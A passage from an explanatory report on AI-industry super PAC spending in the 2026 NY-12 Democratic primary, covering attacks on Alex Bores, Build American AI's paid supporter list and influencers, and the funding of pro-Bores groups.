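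The advertisements annoyed some people at Palantir, where employees were already pressing Karp about the company's work for ICE. Fast Company's *A Palantir cofounder is backing a group attacking Alex Bores* drew on interviews with two current and three former employees. Staff posted the campaign material they received to a Slack channel, according to Developments Today, and one former employee mocked the "principled stance" of a founder who denounced the company's workers "for their own company's choices".

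LTF's hypocrisy makes it hard to believe that the people behind the advertisement were troubled by Palantir's work for ICE, but it has no bearing on whether LTF's claims about Bores were true.

### Computer science as a qualification

Bores had campaigned on his technical training since 2022, when he ran for the Assembly on the idea that "one person in Albany should know how tech works". In a June 2026 article for The Nation, he wrote that he had been the first Democrat with a computer science degree to win an election at any level in New York State. He would have been the second in Congress, according to TechCrunch's *AI companies are spending millions*.

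The degree helped Bores against LTF because technology companies often complain that legislators do not understand what they regulate. Bores told TechCrunch that he could not "be dismissed" in that way. He had also shown drafts of the RAISE Act to contacts in the AI industry, and dropped a requirement for outside audits during the revisions. A startup founder close to him thought this was naive and told him, "Brother, these are not your friends."

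Bores's degree was better evidence of expertise in AI than his time at Palantir. He told Klein that the company had been "aggressively anti-A.I." in those years and had treated AI as marketing. Its engineers connected organizations' separate databases. That experience would help a legislator understand how government agencies buy and use software, but it would help less in judging whether a new AI model was safe to release.

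Bores also slightly overstated his experience. He wrote in The Nation that he had spent "nearly a decade in the tech industry" before running for office, but he joined Palantir in November 2014 and entered the Assembly race in early 2022, a little over seven years later. He spent more than half of that time at Palantir, so he could hardly discuss his tech career without reminding voters of the company in LTF's advertisement.

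## How Build American AI built its list of supporters

While Think Big was attacking Bores over Palantir, LTF's nonprofit affiliate, Build American AI, was advertising nationwide to build a list of supporters. In February 2026 it said it had signed up more than 500,000 "grassroots advocates". It had spent at least half a million dollars on the ads that recruited many of them.

LTF had so few large donors that a member of Congress could easily dismiss its policies as the wishes of a few rich people. Half a million names would suggest that ordinary people wanted the same policies.

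LTF introduced Build American AI in October 2025, about three weeks before it named Bores as its target. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported that the group planned to spend at least $10 million on issue advertising by the spring, while LTF concentrated on elections. Its executive director, Nathan Leamer, had worked in online politics as vice president of public affairs at Zac Moffatt's firm, Targeted Victory, according to Moore (2026) in *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers*.

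### From an advertisement to a letter

Gizmodo reported that LTF and Build American AI began a $10 million campaign for a national AI policy on 24 November 2025, a week after the announcement about Bores. According to a campaign memo described by Newsio (2025), the group planned television, digital and social media advertisements, along with 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices in the first week. Divided evenly among the 535 members of Congress, that would be about 19 calls per office.

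The group collected names through online advertisements. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* describes ads asking viewers to help the American AI industry "beat China" and "keep AI innovation and jobs here at home". In other versions, the group told viewers that "Congress must act now", asked them to support President Trump's call for a national standard, or criticized "state-by-state AI rules".

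Viewers who wanted to help clicked through to a web page and entered their contact details, and the group added them to its list of supporters. Joining was free and didn't commit them to doing anything further.

The group could now ask its new supporter to write to legislators. Its website offered a prewritten letter, which included the line "let's clear away unnecessary regulations". A congressional office that received the letter would see that a constituent had sent it, but not that an advertisement had prompted it.

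In Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters*, the group said its supporters were calling congressional offices, signing petitions and sending letters. They were not giving money. The group hoped to have one million "activists" by Memorial Day, 25 May, four weeks before the primary in NY-12.

### What the signups cost

Build American AI said it had built the list through online petitions and "digital outreach", a phrase that can include paid advertising. Using Google's and Meta's advertising data, Transformer found that the group's signup ads had received 10 million to 12 million views and cost $500,000 to $600,000 by the beginning of March. It concluded that the ads appeared to be the main source of the list.

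If all 500,000 signups came from these advertisements, each signup cost between $1.00 and $1.20, and between 4 and 5 percent of views led to one. LTF's leaders soon gave Punchbowl News a count close to one million. The table shows what each count would imply if the group had bought no other advertising.

| | 500,000 signups | One million signups |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising cost per signup | $1.00 to $1.20 | $0.50 to $0.60 |
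| Signups as a share of views | 4.2 to 5 percent | 8.3 to 10 percent |

Even 4 percent would be a high sign-up rate for online advertising, because most people who see an advertisement do not click on it, and some who do will leave when they reach a form. The same person can see an advertisement several times, so there were probably fewer viewers than views. In that case, the share of viewers who signed up would have to be even higher.

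Most likely, a large part of the list came from sources other than the advertisements Transformer counted. Transformer's figures cover only Google and Meta, and the group was also advertising on television and collecting names through petitions. If half of the 500,000 signups came from the Google and Meta advertisements, those signups cost $2.00 to $2.40 each, and 2 to 2.5 percent of views led to a signup. The second count, of nearly a million, is harder to check because the group may have bought more advertising after the beginning of March.

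The estimate also leaves out staff, design and the cost of running the website, so it is closer to the cost of finding each name than to the full cost of the operation. But the spending also showed millions of people the group's message about China and jobs, whether or not they signed up.

Moore later wrote that the group had spent the money "acquiring a list of followers", which could suggest that it bought an existing list. Transformer, however, wrote that the group paid for advertisements and people then entered their own details.

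### What a signup shows about commitment

Someone who fills in the form liked an appeal enough to respond and share their contact details, which is more than a "like" on social media. But this does not show that they know what preemption is, let alone that they want Congress to override New York's RAISE Act.

The wording of the advertisements makes this a real problem, because a voter who is worried about AI and wants strict rules could agree that "Congress must act now" and sign up. The same voter could support a national standard in the hope that it would be tougher than state law, and LTF's descriptions of the standard were too vague to correct that impression. Anyone who went on to read the letter would have found a request for less regulation, but the group counted supporters whether or not they sent it.

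The number of people who acted after joining would be better evidence of commitment. If the group had published how many supporters sent a letter, how many called and how many did either twice, outsiders could compare those numbers with the total. The group planned for 10,000 calls in a week. Even if it reached that goal and a different supporter made each call, the callers would be 2 percent of a list of 500,000.

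The lack of donations is limited evidence of how much the supporters cared. People who give even $5 to a cause usually care more about it than people who only leave an email address, but a group with donors as rich as LTF's had little reason to ask its supporters for money.

The list does not measure public opinion. It contained roughly one American adult in 500, all of whom had chosen to join, whereas a pollster tries to question a representative sample. The list does not contradict the polls in which large majorities favored AI safety rules.

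Brad Carson of Public First Action called the list "vaporware", meaning software that is advertised but never delivered. He had an obvious interest in belittling it and probably exaggerated. According to Transformer, the list contained many real people, but nobody could say how many of them, if any, were strongly committed to the group's aims.

### Stand With Crypto and the case for paid recruiting

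LTF's founders had seen a similar list work for the crypto industry. Coinbase created the Stand With Crypto Alliance, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit like Build American AI. The alliance had no formal connection to Fairshake, but the two often pursued the same goals.

Stand With Crypto gave candidates letter grades for their positions on crypto and set up local chapters, whose members occasionally wrote to or called their representatives. Its advocates also visited the Capitol at least four times and argued for policies that Coinbase and Fairshake's other donors wanted.

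According to Transformer, few of these advocates became effective organizers, but they changed how people talked about the issue. When opponents saw only a few executives asking for favors, the industry could point to "crypto voters," so politicians who dismissed it risked seeming to dismiss some of their own constituents. Journalists who found little evidence that these voters were numerous still had to mention Stand With Crypto's figures suggesting the opposite.

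Axios noted that the crypto industry claimed to have mobilized 52 million people in 2023. That would be about one American adult in five, so "mobilized" can hardly mean that all of them contacted a politician.

By March 2026, Build American AI had copied the easiest part of this model, the list and the letters. Keeping supporters engaged may have been harder for it than for a crypto group, because people who own crypto can lose money if Congress passes a law they dislike. Someone who signed up to "beat China" had no similar stake in whether states or Congress regulated AI developers.

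The group's best defense is that advocacy organizations of all kinds recruit this way. Axios reported that these organizations often cite the size of their email lists as proof of public support, and Transformer acknowledged that the tactics were not new. Transformer also noted that Public First Action described its work as a fight against "Big Tech" although its only disclosed donor, Anthropic, was a technology company worth $380 billion.

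The advertising is defensible because people cannot join a group they have never heard of, and nobody paid the supporters to sign. A supporter who learns about a cause from an advertisement may care about it as much as one who hears about it from a neighbor.

It is a weaker defense of the word "grassroots", which usually describes people who organize themselves or at least choose their own demands. Here a nonprofit linked to the industry's main super PAC wrote the appeal, paid to distribute it and drafted the letter. It would have been more accurate, though much less impressive, for the group to say that 500,000 people had answered its advertisements. The group was still using the word in August, when it announced a campaign in favor of data centers and listed "grassroots engagement" next to paid advertising, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground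 states* (2026).

### Paid influencers

By the spring of 2026, the group was also paying for messages on other people's accounts. Taylor Lorenz reported in Wired in May that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video. At the rates above, $5,000 would have bought about 4,200 to 5,000 signups.

Lorenz, a reporter who specializes in influencers and politics, had strong evidence because she had received an offer herself. A staff member at SM4, the agency running the campaign for Build American AI, told her that the aim was to shift public debate subtly by presenting China's progress in AI as a serious risk to Americans. The suggested subjects included jobs, data privacy and national security, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*.

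The message was close to the "beat China" appeal in the group's own advertisements. People who saw those advertisements could look up the sponsor, but a follower who heard the message from a favorite TikTok creator might take it for the creator's own opinion, and the group presumably thought that was worth paying for.

A later investigation found a larger operation but connected less of it to the group. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026 by the Midas Project, a watchdog organization, identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to promote articles about AI. Philip Dowdell, who wrote it, noticed that their links all passed through the same tracking address and traced it to Urban Legend, a right-wing marketing firm that pays creators for results such as clicks, signups or donations. Urban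 Legend declined to comment.

Most of the posts did not mention a sponsor. One disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI. This is reasonable evidence that the group was one of the firm's clients, but it does not justify crediting the group with the whole operation. Many of the articles attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke". It would have been strange for Build American AI to pay for these when OpenAI's president was one of LTF's largest donors.

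### The false accounts

In June 2026, the month of the primary, Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project connected Build American AI to two anonymous X accounts that appeared to be on opposite sides of the argument over AI. One, "Doomers are dumb", mocked people who thought the technology was dangerous. The other, "John Doomer", posed as one of those people and made them look violent or absurd.

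Obsolete quotes some of their findings. "John Doomer" answered a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911". Other posts predicted an AI apocalypse in less than a year and boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to sabotage the cooling in their data centers. The rifle picture was posted two weeks before an attack on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. People associated with LTF had blamed this kind of language for attacks on Altman.

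The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* summarized the same investigation. It described a network of anonymous accounts that personally attacked lawmakers and advocates who wanted stronger AI oversight, and used pictures of people with Down syndrome to mock the industry's critics. It also said that almost no one spread the posts except LTF's affiliates, including Josh Vlasto, and the OpenAI executive Jason Kwon.

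That summary's headline accused LTF of funding the posts, but its text said only that the accounts had ties to people connected with LTF. Vlasto could have shared a post without knowing who wrote it. Still, the investigation raised questions that Build American AI did not answer well. According to a July Politico profile of LTF's leaders, the group said that the accounts were not a core part of its strategy, which is not a denial. Politico described "John Doomer" as a strawman for the arguments that LTF thought its opponents were making.

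LTF had given a fuller answer to an earlier accusation. In April, Johnston found that Build American AI was paying a contractor that used AI "journalists" to attack critics of the industry. LTF replied that it had not known about the platform, which an outside vendor had used without permission, and that it had stopped working with the vendor. This is plausible for a network that hired outside firms for so much of its work, but a second case makes it somewhat less convincing as a general excuse.

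Only Build American AI could check its count of supporters for duplicates and invented names, so outsiders had to trust the total. The group's links to an invented critic of AI gave them less reason to do so, but none of this means that the names on the list were false.

### Whether the list played a part in NY-12

No public evidence shows that anyone used the list against Bores. The group described its supporters' work as lobbying Congress, and Bores was not yet a member. Still, there was some reason to expect the list to be used against him, because Axios wrote when LTF introduced the group that it seemed ready to go after politicians who wanted states to regulate AI, and Bores was the best-known example in New York.

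The list was also too small to have much effect in one district. If supporters were spread evenly across the 435 congressional districts, a list of 500,000 would include about 1,150 people in NY-12, and a list of one million about 2,300. Only registered Democrats among them could vote in the primary, which Lasher won by 4,303 votes. An appeal to support President Trump probably attracted fewer people in Manhattan than in most places.

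Think Big's unexplained payments for texting services leave a small possibility that it texted people on Build American AI's list. But people who had signed up to help the AI industry were unlikely to be swayed by Think Big's main argument against Bores, that he had once worked for a technology company.

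## The charge that AI billionaires and Trump donors were buying the seat

Bores responded to the advertisements about his former employer mainly by pointing out who had paid for them. He and his supporters said a few billionaires who also funded Donald Trump were trying to decide a Democratic primary.

The first versions of this charge did not mention Trump. On 17 November 2025, the day LTF named Bores as a target, The Tech Oversight Project called the attack "a badge of honor". Its director, Sacha Haworth, said that anyone "Big Tech billionaires" attacked by name was probably doing the right thing. The following week, Bores told Semafor that LTF's backers wanted "unbridled control over the American worker".

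By late February, Bores was calling Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and Greg Brockman "Trump mega-donors", a phrase he used in a West Side Rag interview, *Meet the UES Candidate Running to Represent Both the UES and UWS* (Saltonstall, 2026). On 11 May he went further, saying in PoliticsNY's *Campaign Insiders* (2026) that "three of Trump's largest donors created a Super PAC" that was spending $10 million against him.

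His allies said much the same. Our Revolution, a progressive group that grew out of Bernie Sanders's 2016 presidential campaign, blamed "Trump-aligned megadonors and tech billionaires" in its endorsement, *Alex Bores for Congress in NY-12*, and asked whether billionaires could "buy Democratic primaries". During the debate on 4 June, PIX11 ran a pro-Bores advertisement in which a robotic voice introduced itself as "the AI super PAC funded by Trump's megadonors", according to *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway’s ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist debated* (Izaguirre, 2026).

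### What the donors gave to Trump

The table shows the large gifts that LTF's best-known backers made to help Trump. MAGA Inc. is his main super PAC.

| Donor | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg and Anna Brockman | No large gift | $25 million to MAGA Inc. | $25 million |
| Marc Andreessen | $2.5 million to a pro-Trump super PAC, and $844,600 to Trump's campaign and the Republican Party | $3 million to MAGA Inc. | $6.3 million |
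| Ben Horowitz | $2.5 million to a pro-Trump super PAC | $3 million to MAGA Inc. | $5.5 million |
| Joe Lonsdale | $1 million to America PAC | No large gift known | $1 million |

The charge fits the Brockmans best. In September 2025, they gave $25 million to MAGA Inc. and the same amount to LTF. Greg Brockman was one of three donors who supplied more than half of the $102 million MAGA Inc. raised in the second half of the year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026).

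Brockman was also new to large political donations. Before that September, his largest federal contribution was $2,700 to Hillary Clinton in 2016, according to NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging*. On New Year's Eve, he said that he and his wife had started giving because they believed the country "must work closely with builders, researchers, and entrepreneurs" on AI.

Andreessen and Horowitz announced their support for Trump in July 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Silicon Valley's Andreessen, Horowitz Give Millions to Trump* (2024) identified their gifts that year, and Axios' *Crypto donations flood Trump's super PAC* (2025) reported that each gave MAGA Inc. $3 million in the first half of 2025. The investor Jeff Yass gave MAGA Inc. far more, $15 million, in the same six months, according to NOTUS. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, calculated that 62 percent of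 MAGA Inc.'s money came from donors of $5 million or more, a threshold that neither Andreessen nor Horowitz reached.

In October 2024, Horowitz told his staff that he and his wife, Felicia, would also make a "significant" donation to Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, according to *Ben Horowitz will donate to Harris campaign after Trump support* (Carson and McBride, 2024).

Lonsdale gave $1 million to America PAC through his company, Lonsdale Enterprises, according to the group's FEC filing for April to June 2024. The group raised $8.75 million in those months. It was working to elect Trump, and Elon Musk gave it $75 million over the next three months, Fortune (2024) reported. Chris Gober, the Texas Republican whom LTF later supported for Congress, signed the FEC filing as treasurer.

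The pro-Bores advertisement was right that Trump's megadonors funded the super PAC, since nearly all of LTF's reported money came from the Brockmans and Andreessen Horowitz. Bores's phrase "three of Trump's largest donors" was accurate for Brockman but exaggerated for the other two. An Associated Press story in Newsday used the more careful phrase "major Trump donors", though it listed Lonsdale and left out Horowitz.

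### LTF's Democratic ties

LTF answered that it worked with both parties. When LTF launched, Fortune reported that the group would back Democrats as well as Republicans, and it did. By early June, "pro-innovation" super PACs, Transformer's term for groups on LTF's side, had spent $982,690 to support Ritchie Torres, a Bronx Democrat whose primary was on the same day as Bores's. They had spent a little over four times as much against Bores by then.

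Some of the people behind LTF were Democrats too. Vlasto had worked for Senator Chuck Schumer, and Ron Conway, whose money paid for the first advertisement against Bores, is a longtime Democratic donor. The claim that Trump's donors were paying for the attacks was therefore wrong about that advertisement, but they did supply nearly all the money that followed.

Andreessen Horowitz and its partners also gave to individual Democrats. Follow the Crypto lists gifts in the 2026 election cycle to Torres, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and Representative Dan Goldman, whose district was next to NY-12. It also lists gifts to two members of the House Democratic leadership, Katherine Clark and Pete Aguilar. But the firm and its partners gave $188,600 to the Democrats' Senate campaign committee, compared with $6 million to MAGA Inc. and $1.75 million to a super PAC supporting Senate Republicans.

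LTF can fairly be called bipartisan for the candidates it supported, but the word poorly describes where its largest donors had put their money. Its support for some Democrats also does little to rebut the charge, because in a district where no Republican can win, a Trump donor who wants to influence the result has to do it through the Democratic primary.

### The White House's objections

The White House disliked LTF, which is the stronger evidence against treating it as an arm of Trump's operation. NBC News reported in October 2025 that LTF had launched without consulting Trump's aides, who feared that it would help Democrats retake Congress. A White House official said that a group run by Schumer "acolytes" would "not have the blessing of the president or his team", and told donors to "think twice about getting on the wrong side of Trump world". The Brockmans had given MAGA Inc. $25 million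 the month before.

Trump's allies later started their own pro-AI group, Innovation Council Action, and planned to spend $100 million on the midterms, according to Fox News' *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push*. Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* reported that the group stayed out of the primaries in which LTF and Public First were spending heavily. No public evidence connects Trump or his staff to the campaign against Bores.

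LTF and the White House wanted similar policies. Fortune described LTF as aligned with David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, who favored light regulation. Bores could accurately say that LTF's donors had funded Trump and that LTF agreed with Trump on AI, but neither fact means that LTF was working for Trump.

### Where the charge went too far

Bores's most serious claim was that the donors had bought a policy. He told Saltonstall that "what they got in exchange for that support" was Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws. The timing fits, since the Brockmans gave their $25 million about three months before Trump signed it. But the White House already wanted light regulation when LTF launched in August, before that gift. Andreessen was also an adviser to Trump, so he could press his views without tying them to a payment. The donors may have hoped for such an order,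 and their money may have helped them be heard, but nobody has published evidence of an exchange.

In the same interview, Bores told the story in the wrong order. He said the donors obtained the executive order, he then got his bill through anyway, and they "created a Super PAC" in response. LTF launched after the legislature passed the RAISE Act, but two months before Bores entered the race and four months before the executive order.

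LTF had threatened to spend $10 million, but Bores repeatedly described that sum as actual spending. When PoliticsNY published his remark in May, Think Big had reported spending about $2.4 million against him. He used the $10 million figure again in The Nation on 16 June, and the final total was still lower than that. LTF has little basis for objecting, because it announced the figure itself.

"Buying the seat" is also a loose description, because LTF was paying to keep Bores out of Congress and did not fund ads supporting any of his opponents. The winner, Lasher, owed it nothing. On primary night, he told both groups of AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you", according to Fortune (2026). Our Revolution's other worry, that billionaires could intimidate lawmakers, describes LTF's strategy better.

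### Why the charge suited the district

The main candidates all promised to fight Trump, and at the June debate they argued about who would be his toughest opponent. George Conway was running on impeachment, and Lasher had the support of Nadler, who had led impeachment hearings against Trump. Bores needed a way to show that he would be more effective than his rivals.

Bores used the donors' support for Trump to set himself apart from his rivals. He told West Side Rag that every candidate was promising to fight Trump but that he was the only one Trump's donors were "fighting back against". This let him present each new attack as evidence for his candidacy. In The Nation he called Leading the Future's spending "a credential" and compared himself to Franklin Roosevelt, who told a crowd in 1936 that he welcomed the hatred of his wealthy opponents.

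The charge also helped Bores answer advertisements about Palantir's work for ICE without having to explain a database patent. Voters who disliked that work might still distrust the advertisements if they knew that supporters of Trump, who had ordered the deportations, were paying for them.

Democrats elsewhere were already attacking the industry in similar terms. In *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Weigel (2025) wrote that accusing Republicans of giving technology companies whatever they wanted was "second nature to most Democrats". Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut said in November 2025 that the AI industry "controls this White House". Weigel also reported that Democrats had won that month's elections wherever they campaigned for limits on AI, such as making data centers pay more for their own electricity.

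Attacking Leading the Future's donors as billionaires probably helped Bores less than tying them to Trump, because the district is one of the country's richest and its fund managers and law partners regularly make political donations themselves. That may be one reason he stressed the Trump connection more as the primary approached. Another is that the Brockmans' gift to MAGA Inc. became public only around New Year.

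Bores's opponents could not easily defend LTF's donors, so they attacked the money supporting him. Jack Schlossberg told Bores that he was in the middle of a "civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic" that had nothing to do with Trump's donors.

### Press coverage and donations

Nine days after LTF's announcement, Weigel wrote in Semafor that the group had picked its first target "and missed". He said Bores had not been close to the front of the field and that becoming the first enemy of a $100 million group was "a nice boost". The attack later brought Bores a sympathetic New York Times column, a long interview with Ezra Klein and space in The Nation to make his own case.

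It also changed the questions local journalists asked Bores. West Side Rag was interviewing as many candidates as it could, so he would probably have appeared there anyway. But Saltonstall told him readers seemed confused by all the mailers and advertisements and asked him to explain them. Bores used his answer to name LTF's donors to readers in Lasher's part of the district.

By June, Bores was hard to avoid. During a commercial break in the PIX11 debate, three of the five ads were about him, two of them favorable. Izaguirre wrote for the Associated Press that the spending had "seemed to elevate his campaign, rather than damage him".

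The effect on his fundraising is harder to measure. His spokesperson, Alyssa Cass, said he was raising money "wherever he can get it to fight back". But the $1.2 million he raised on his first day, in October, came before the attack and made up more than half of his $2.2 million total for the year.

Bores raised about $2.5 million between the second day and 3 June. Even if all of it had been a response to LTF's attack, it was less than LTF had spent against him by then. The attack must have brought in less than that, because some of the money arrived before LTF named him and a candidate with such a strong start would have raised more in any case, but public data don't show how much less.

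### Where Bores's donors lived

Most of Bores' money came from outside New York. City & State's *Only 12% of Alex Bores’ donations come from NY-12* (2026) examined the candidates' filings in February and found that 22 percent of his money came from the city and almost half from California. Berkeley, a city of about 122,000 people, accounted for 17 percent, slightly more than all of Manhattan. City & State linked this to his background in technology and to effective altruism networks on the West Coast.

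The table's last column shows each candidate's total multiplied by City & State's figure for the share that came from Manhattan. The results are rough because campaigns do not have to list the addresses of people who give $200 or less.

| Candidate | Raised by the end of 2025 | Share from Manhattan | Approximate amount from Manhattan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores | $2.2 million | 16 percent | $350,000 |
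| Micah Lasher | $1.4 million | 68 percent | $950,000 |
| Jack Schlossberg | $1.1 million | 41 percent | $450,000 |

Cass replied that Bores had raised the second-most locally among the candidates still in the race, and in less time than his rivals. City & State put his in-district total at more than $260,000 and called it in line with his top competitors. His low percentage therefore partly reflects how much he raised elsewhere. But Lasher raised far more in Manhattan, even though his overall total was smaller. Lasher's campaign manager, Caroline Crowell, joked that "we're gonna get crushed in those Berkeley election districts".

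These figures make it hard to describe the contest as local people against outside money. Our Revolution called Bores's campaign a "grassroots movement", yet much of his support came from California, where Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI are based. About 5 percent of his money from the district came from current or former Palantir employees, which would be roughly $13,000.

His donors did differ from LTF's in how much each could give. A Berkeley engineer could give Bores's campaign at most $3,500 for the primary, whereas Greg Brockman had given LTF $12.5 million. Bores supporters who wanted to spend more than the limit had to use super PACs of their own.

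## The outside money that supported Bores

Four super PACs did most of the outside spending for Bores. Their independent expenditures came to roughly $16 million, about twice what LTF spent against him.

| Super PAC | Known donors | Spending under way by | Spent for Bores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Public First Action and its central super PAC | 19 February 2026 | $13.2 million |
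| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen | 30 April | $1.9 million |
| Dream NYC | Mainly Daniel Ziegler, an Anthropic researcher | 31 March | $0.58 million by 4 June |
| Guardrails Alliance | Unions, progressive groups and technology workers | 18 June | Nearly $0.3 million |

### Public First Action and its super PACs

Brad Carson and Chris Stewart founded Public First Action in 2025 to oppose Leading the Future. The nonprofit works with three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and a central committee called Public First supports both.

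On 30 June 2026, a week after the primary, the group said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). By the group's own figures, Anthropic had given $20 million, about a quarter of the total, although Citation Needed's *Public First* describes the network as "funded chiefly" by the company. Carson said the group had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations before Anthropic gave anything (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, *OpenAI’s backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator*, 2026). He did not name the organizations, and the law did not require him to.

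Jobs and Democracy PAC received money by two routes. Most of it came directly from the nonprofit, which gave $15.4 million of the $20.74 million the PAC had raised by the end of September, according to Transformer. The public cannot tell who gave the nonprofit that money.

The second route was the Public First super PAC, which has to name its donors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave it $1 million on 4 May. Four Anthropic employees gave another $2.15 million between 8 and 11 June, including $999,900 from Peter Lofgren, the largest of the four gifts. Axios reported that Public First raised about $3.4 million that quarter and transferred $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC.

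Jobs and Democracy PAC began its spending for Bores with $450,000 in February. By 4 June it had spent $3.01 million, still less than Think Big, and it spent about $10 million more in the 19 days before the vote.

### The limit on Anthropic's gift

When Anthropic (2026) announced its $20 million gift on 12 February, it said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while governments made AI policy. It said the money would support public education about AI and promote safeguards. The policies it called for included transparency rules for the most powerful models, export controls on AI chips and no preemption of state laws unless Congress enacted stronger ones.

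The announcement mentioned no limit on election spending. It complained that "vast resources" had gone to political organizations on the other side, so a reader could easily have taken the gift for campaign money. Bloomberg Government described it that way in its headline, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

By late May, Anthropic had clarified that its earlier gift to Public First Action could not pay for election advertisements. When it gave the group another $20 million on 21 July, Anthropic (2026) wrote that neither gift could be used to help or defeat a candidate at any level of government.

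Such a limit keeps a donor's money out of elections, but the gift can still increase what the group spends on them. Suppose a nonprofit has $30 million from other donors and plans to spend half on education and half on elections. A company then gives it $20 million for education only. The nonprofit can pay for its education program with the gift and move the $15 million it had set aside for education into elections. That doubles its election spending to $30 million without using any of the company's money.

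The gift freed no other money for Bores if the nonprofit added it to the education program and left its election budget unchanged. Public First Action does not publish its budget, so outsiders cannot tell how much election money, if any, the gift freed. The group had raised about $40 million from other donors by the last days of the campaign, more than enough to cover the $15.4 million it gave Jobs and Democracy PAC. Both Anthropic's statement and the suspicion that its gift freed other money for Bores are therefore plausible.

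The gift may also have helped Public First Action comply with the tax rules for 501(c)(4) nonprofits, which forbid them from making election work their primary activity. If primary activity is measured by spending, each dollar that Public First Action spent on education allowed it to spend nearly another dollar on elections. Anthropic could have avoided both problems by giving to an organization that did no election work.

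The limit did not apply to Anthropic's employees when they spent their own money. They gave about $4 million to Public First, Jobs and Democracy PAC and Dream NYC, and $263,000 to Bores's campaign, according to Transformer's *Anthropic*. These gifts were personal, like the Brockmans' gifts to LTF, so anyone who treats Greg Brockman's money as OpenAI's should also treat Amodei's as Anthropic's, although Brockman and his wife gave 25 times as much.

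### Larsen, Dream NYC and Guardrails Alliance

Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple and an investor in Anthropic, supplied almost all the money for his super PAC, You Can Push Back. Its FEC report for May 2026 lists total receipts of $3,515,912, all but $1,500 of it from Larsen. He had contributed $3.5 million before May.

News reports usually gave the full $3.5 million as his spending for Bores, but the committee had reported only $1.9 million in independent expenditures by the end of May. It had spent another $1.04 million on running costs, including $350,000 for "field program consulting" and $250,000 to a consulting firm in Albany. Much of this may have gone toward helping Bores, but the committee's report does not show which race it was for.

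A 9 June filing shows that the committee had also spent $949,259 on Manny Rutinel, a House candidate in Colorado. That was more than the $579,598 it had in the bank at the end of May, so it must have raised more money or gone into debt.

Dream NYC was smaller and supported only Bores. By the end of March it had raised $402,510, including $290,000 from Ziegler and $100,000 from Dylan Mavrides of the trading firm Jane Street. Ziegler eventually gave $790,000. *Mission Local*, a San Francisco news site, found that Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, had given $200,000.

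Some OpenAI employees gave money to help elect Bores while the company's president was funding the effort to defeat him, which complicates the idea of a contest between two companies. Mission Local found that 16 employees had given Bores's campaign a total of $86,000, and that two had given $205,000 to Guardrails Alliance. These sums are far smaller than what the Brockmans gave LTF.

Guardrails Alliance registered in May and started advertising five days before the primary, spending $250,000 on two videos. Its institutional backers included the American Federation of Teachers, the American Association of University Professors and the Working Families Party, a progressive party influential in New York. In one video, Guardrails Alliance told voters that "AI oligarchs and one of Trump’s biggest donors" were spending millions to buy the seat.

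That message had to come from a sponsor without an AI company behind it. Adam Green, a board member of the alliance's sister nonprofit, told Wimbish that Anthropic "doesn’t have clean hands" when it warns voters about the industry. The alliance could not match LTF's budget, so Green wanted to turn LTF's spending "from an asset to a liability". He pointed to Elon Musk's spending on a Wisconsin Supreme Court race, which he said had motivated people to vote against Musk's side.

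### Why the published totals differ

Journalists published at least six totals for the race, from about $10 million to more than $40 million. They added up the money on different dates and included different groups.

The lowest total comes from City & State's *AI and crypto take center stage at NY-12 debate* (2026), written before most of the spending. The highest, in Gizmodo's *The New York Democratic Primaries Are Also a Battleground*, includes money for and against every candidate. AInauten's *Big tech spent millions on a single US congressional race* puts spending by groups linked to the technology industry at more than $24 million.

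| Source | Date | For Bores | Against Bores | Total | Groups counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City & State | 4 June | $6.3 million | $4.1 million | $10.4 million | All outside groups |
| Michigan Public | 22 June | Not given | Not given | Over $15 million | Groups linked to Anthropic or OpenAI |
| NOTUS | Just before the primary | $12 million | $8 million | $20 million | Public First and LTF |
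| Gizmodo | 23 June | Not given | Not given | Over $40 million | All outside groups, for any candidate |
| Rogelberg | 26 June | $19 million | $8 million | $27 million | AI super PACs |
| AInauten | After the primary | About $16 million | Over $8 million | Over $24 million | Technology-linked groups |

AInauten does not give a separate figure for Bores's supporters, so the $16 million in the table is the difference between its other two numbers.

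Rogelberg, writing in Fortune, gave the best-known total, $27 million, of which $8 million was spent against Bores and $19 million for him. The $8 million matches the FEC filings, but the $19 million is probably too high. Rogelberg took her national totals from Transformer's tracker and may have taken the $19 million from it too. The tracker lists $15.03 million from Jobs and Democracy PAC for Bores, while Citation Needed lists $13.2 million. With the other three super PACs included, the total for Bores is about $18 million using the tracker's figure and about $16 million using Citation Needed's.

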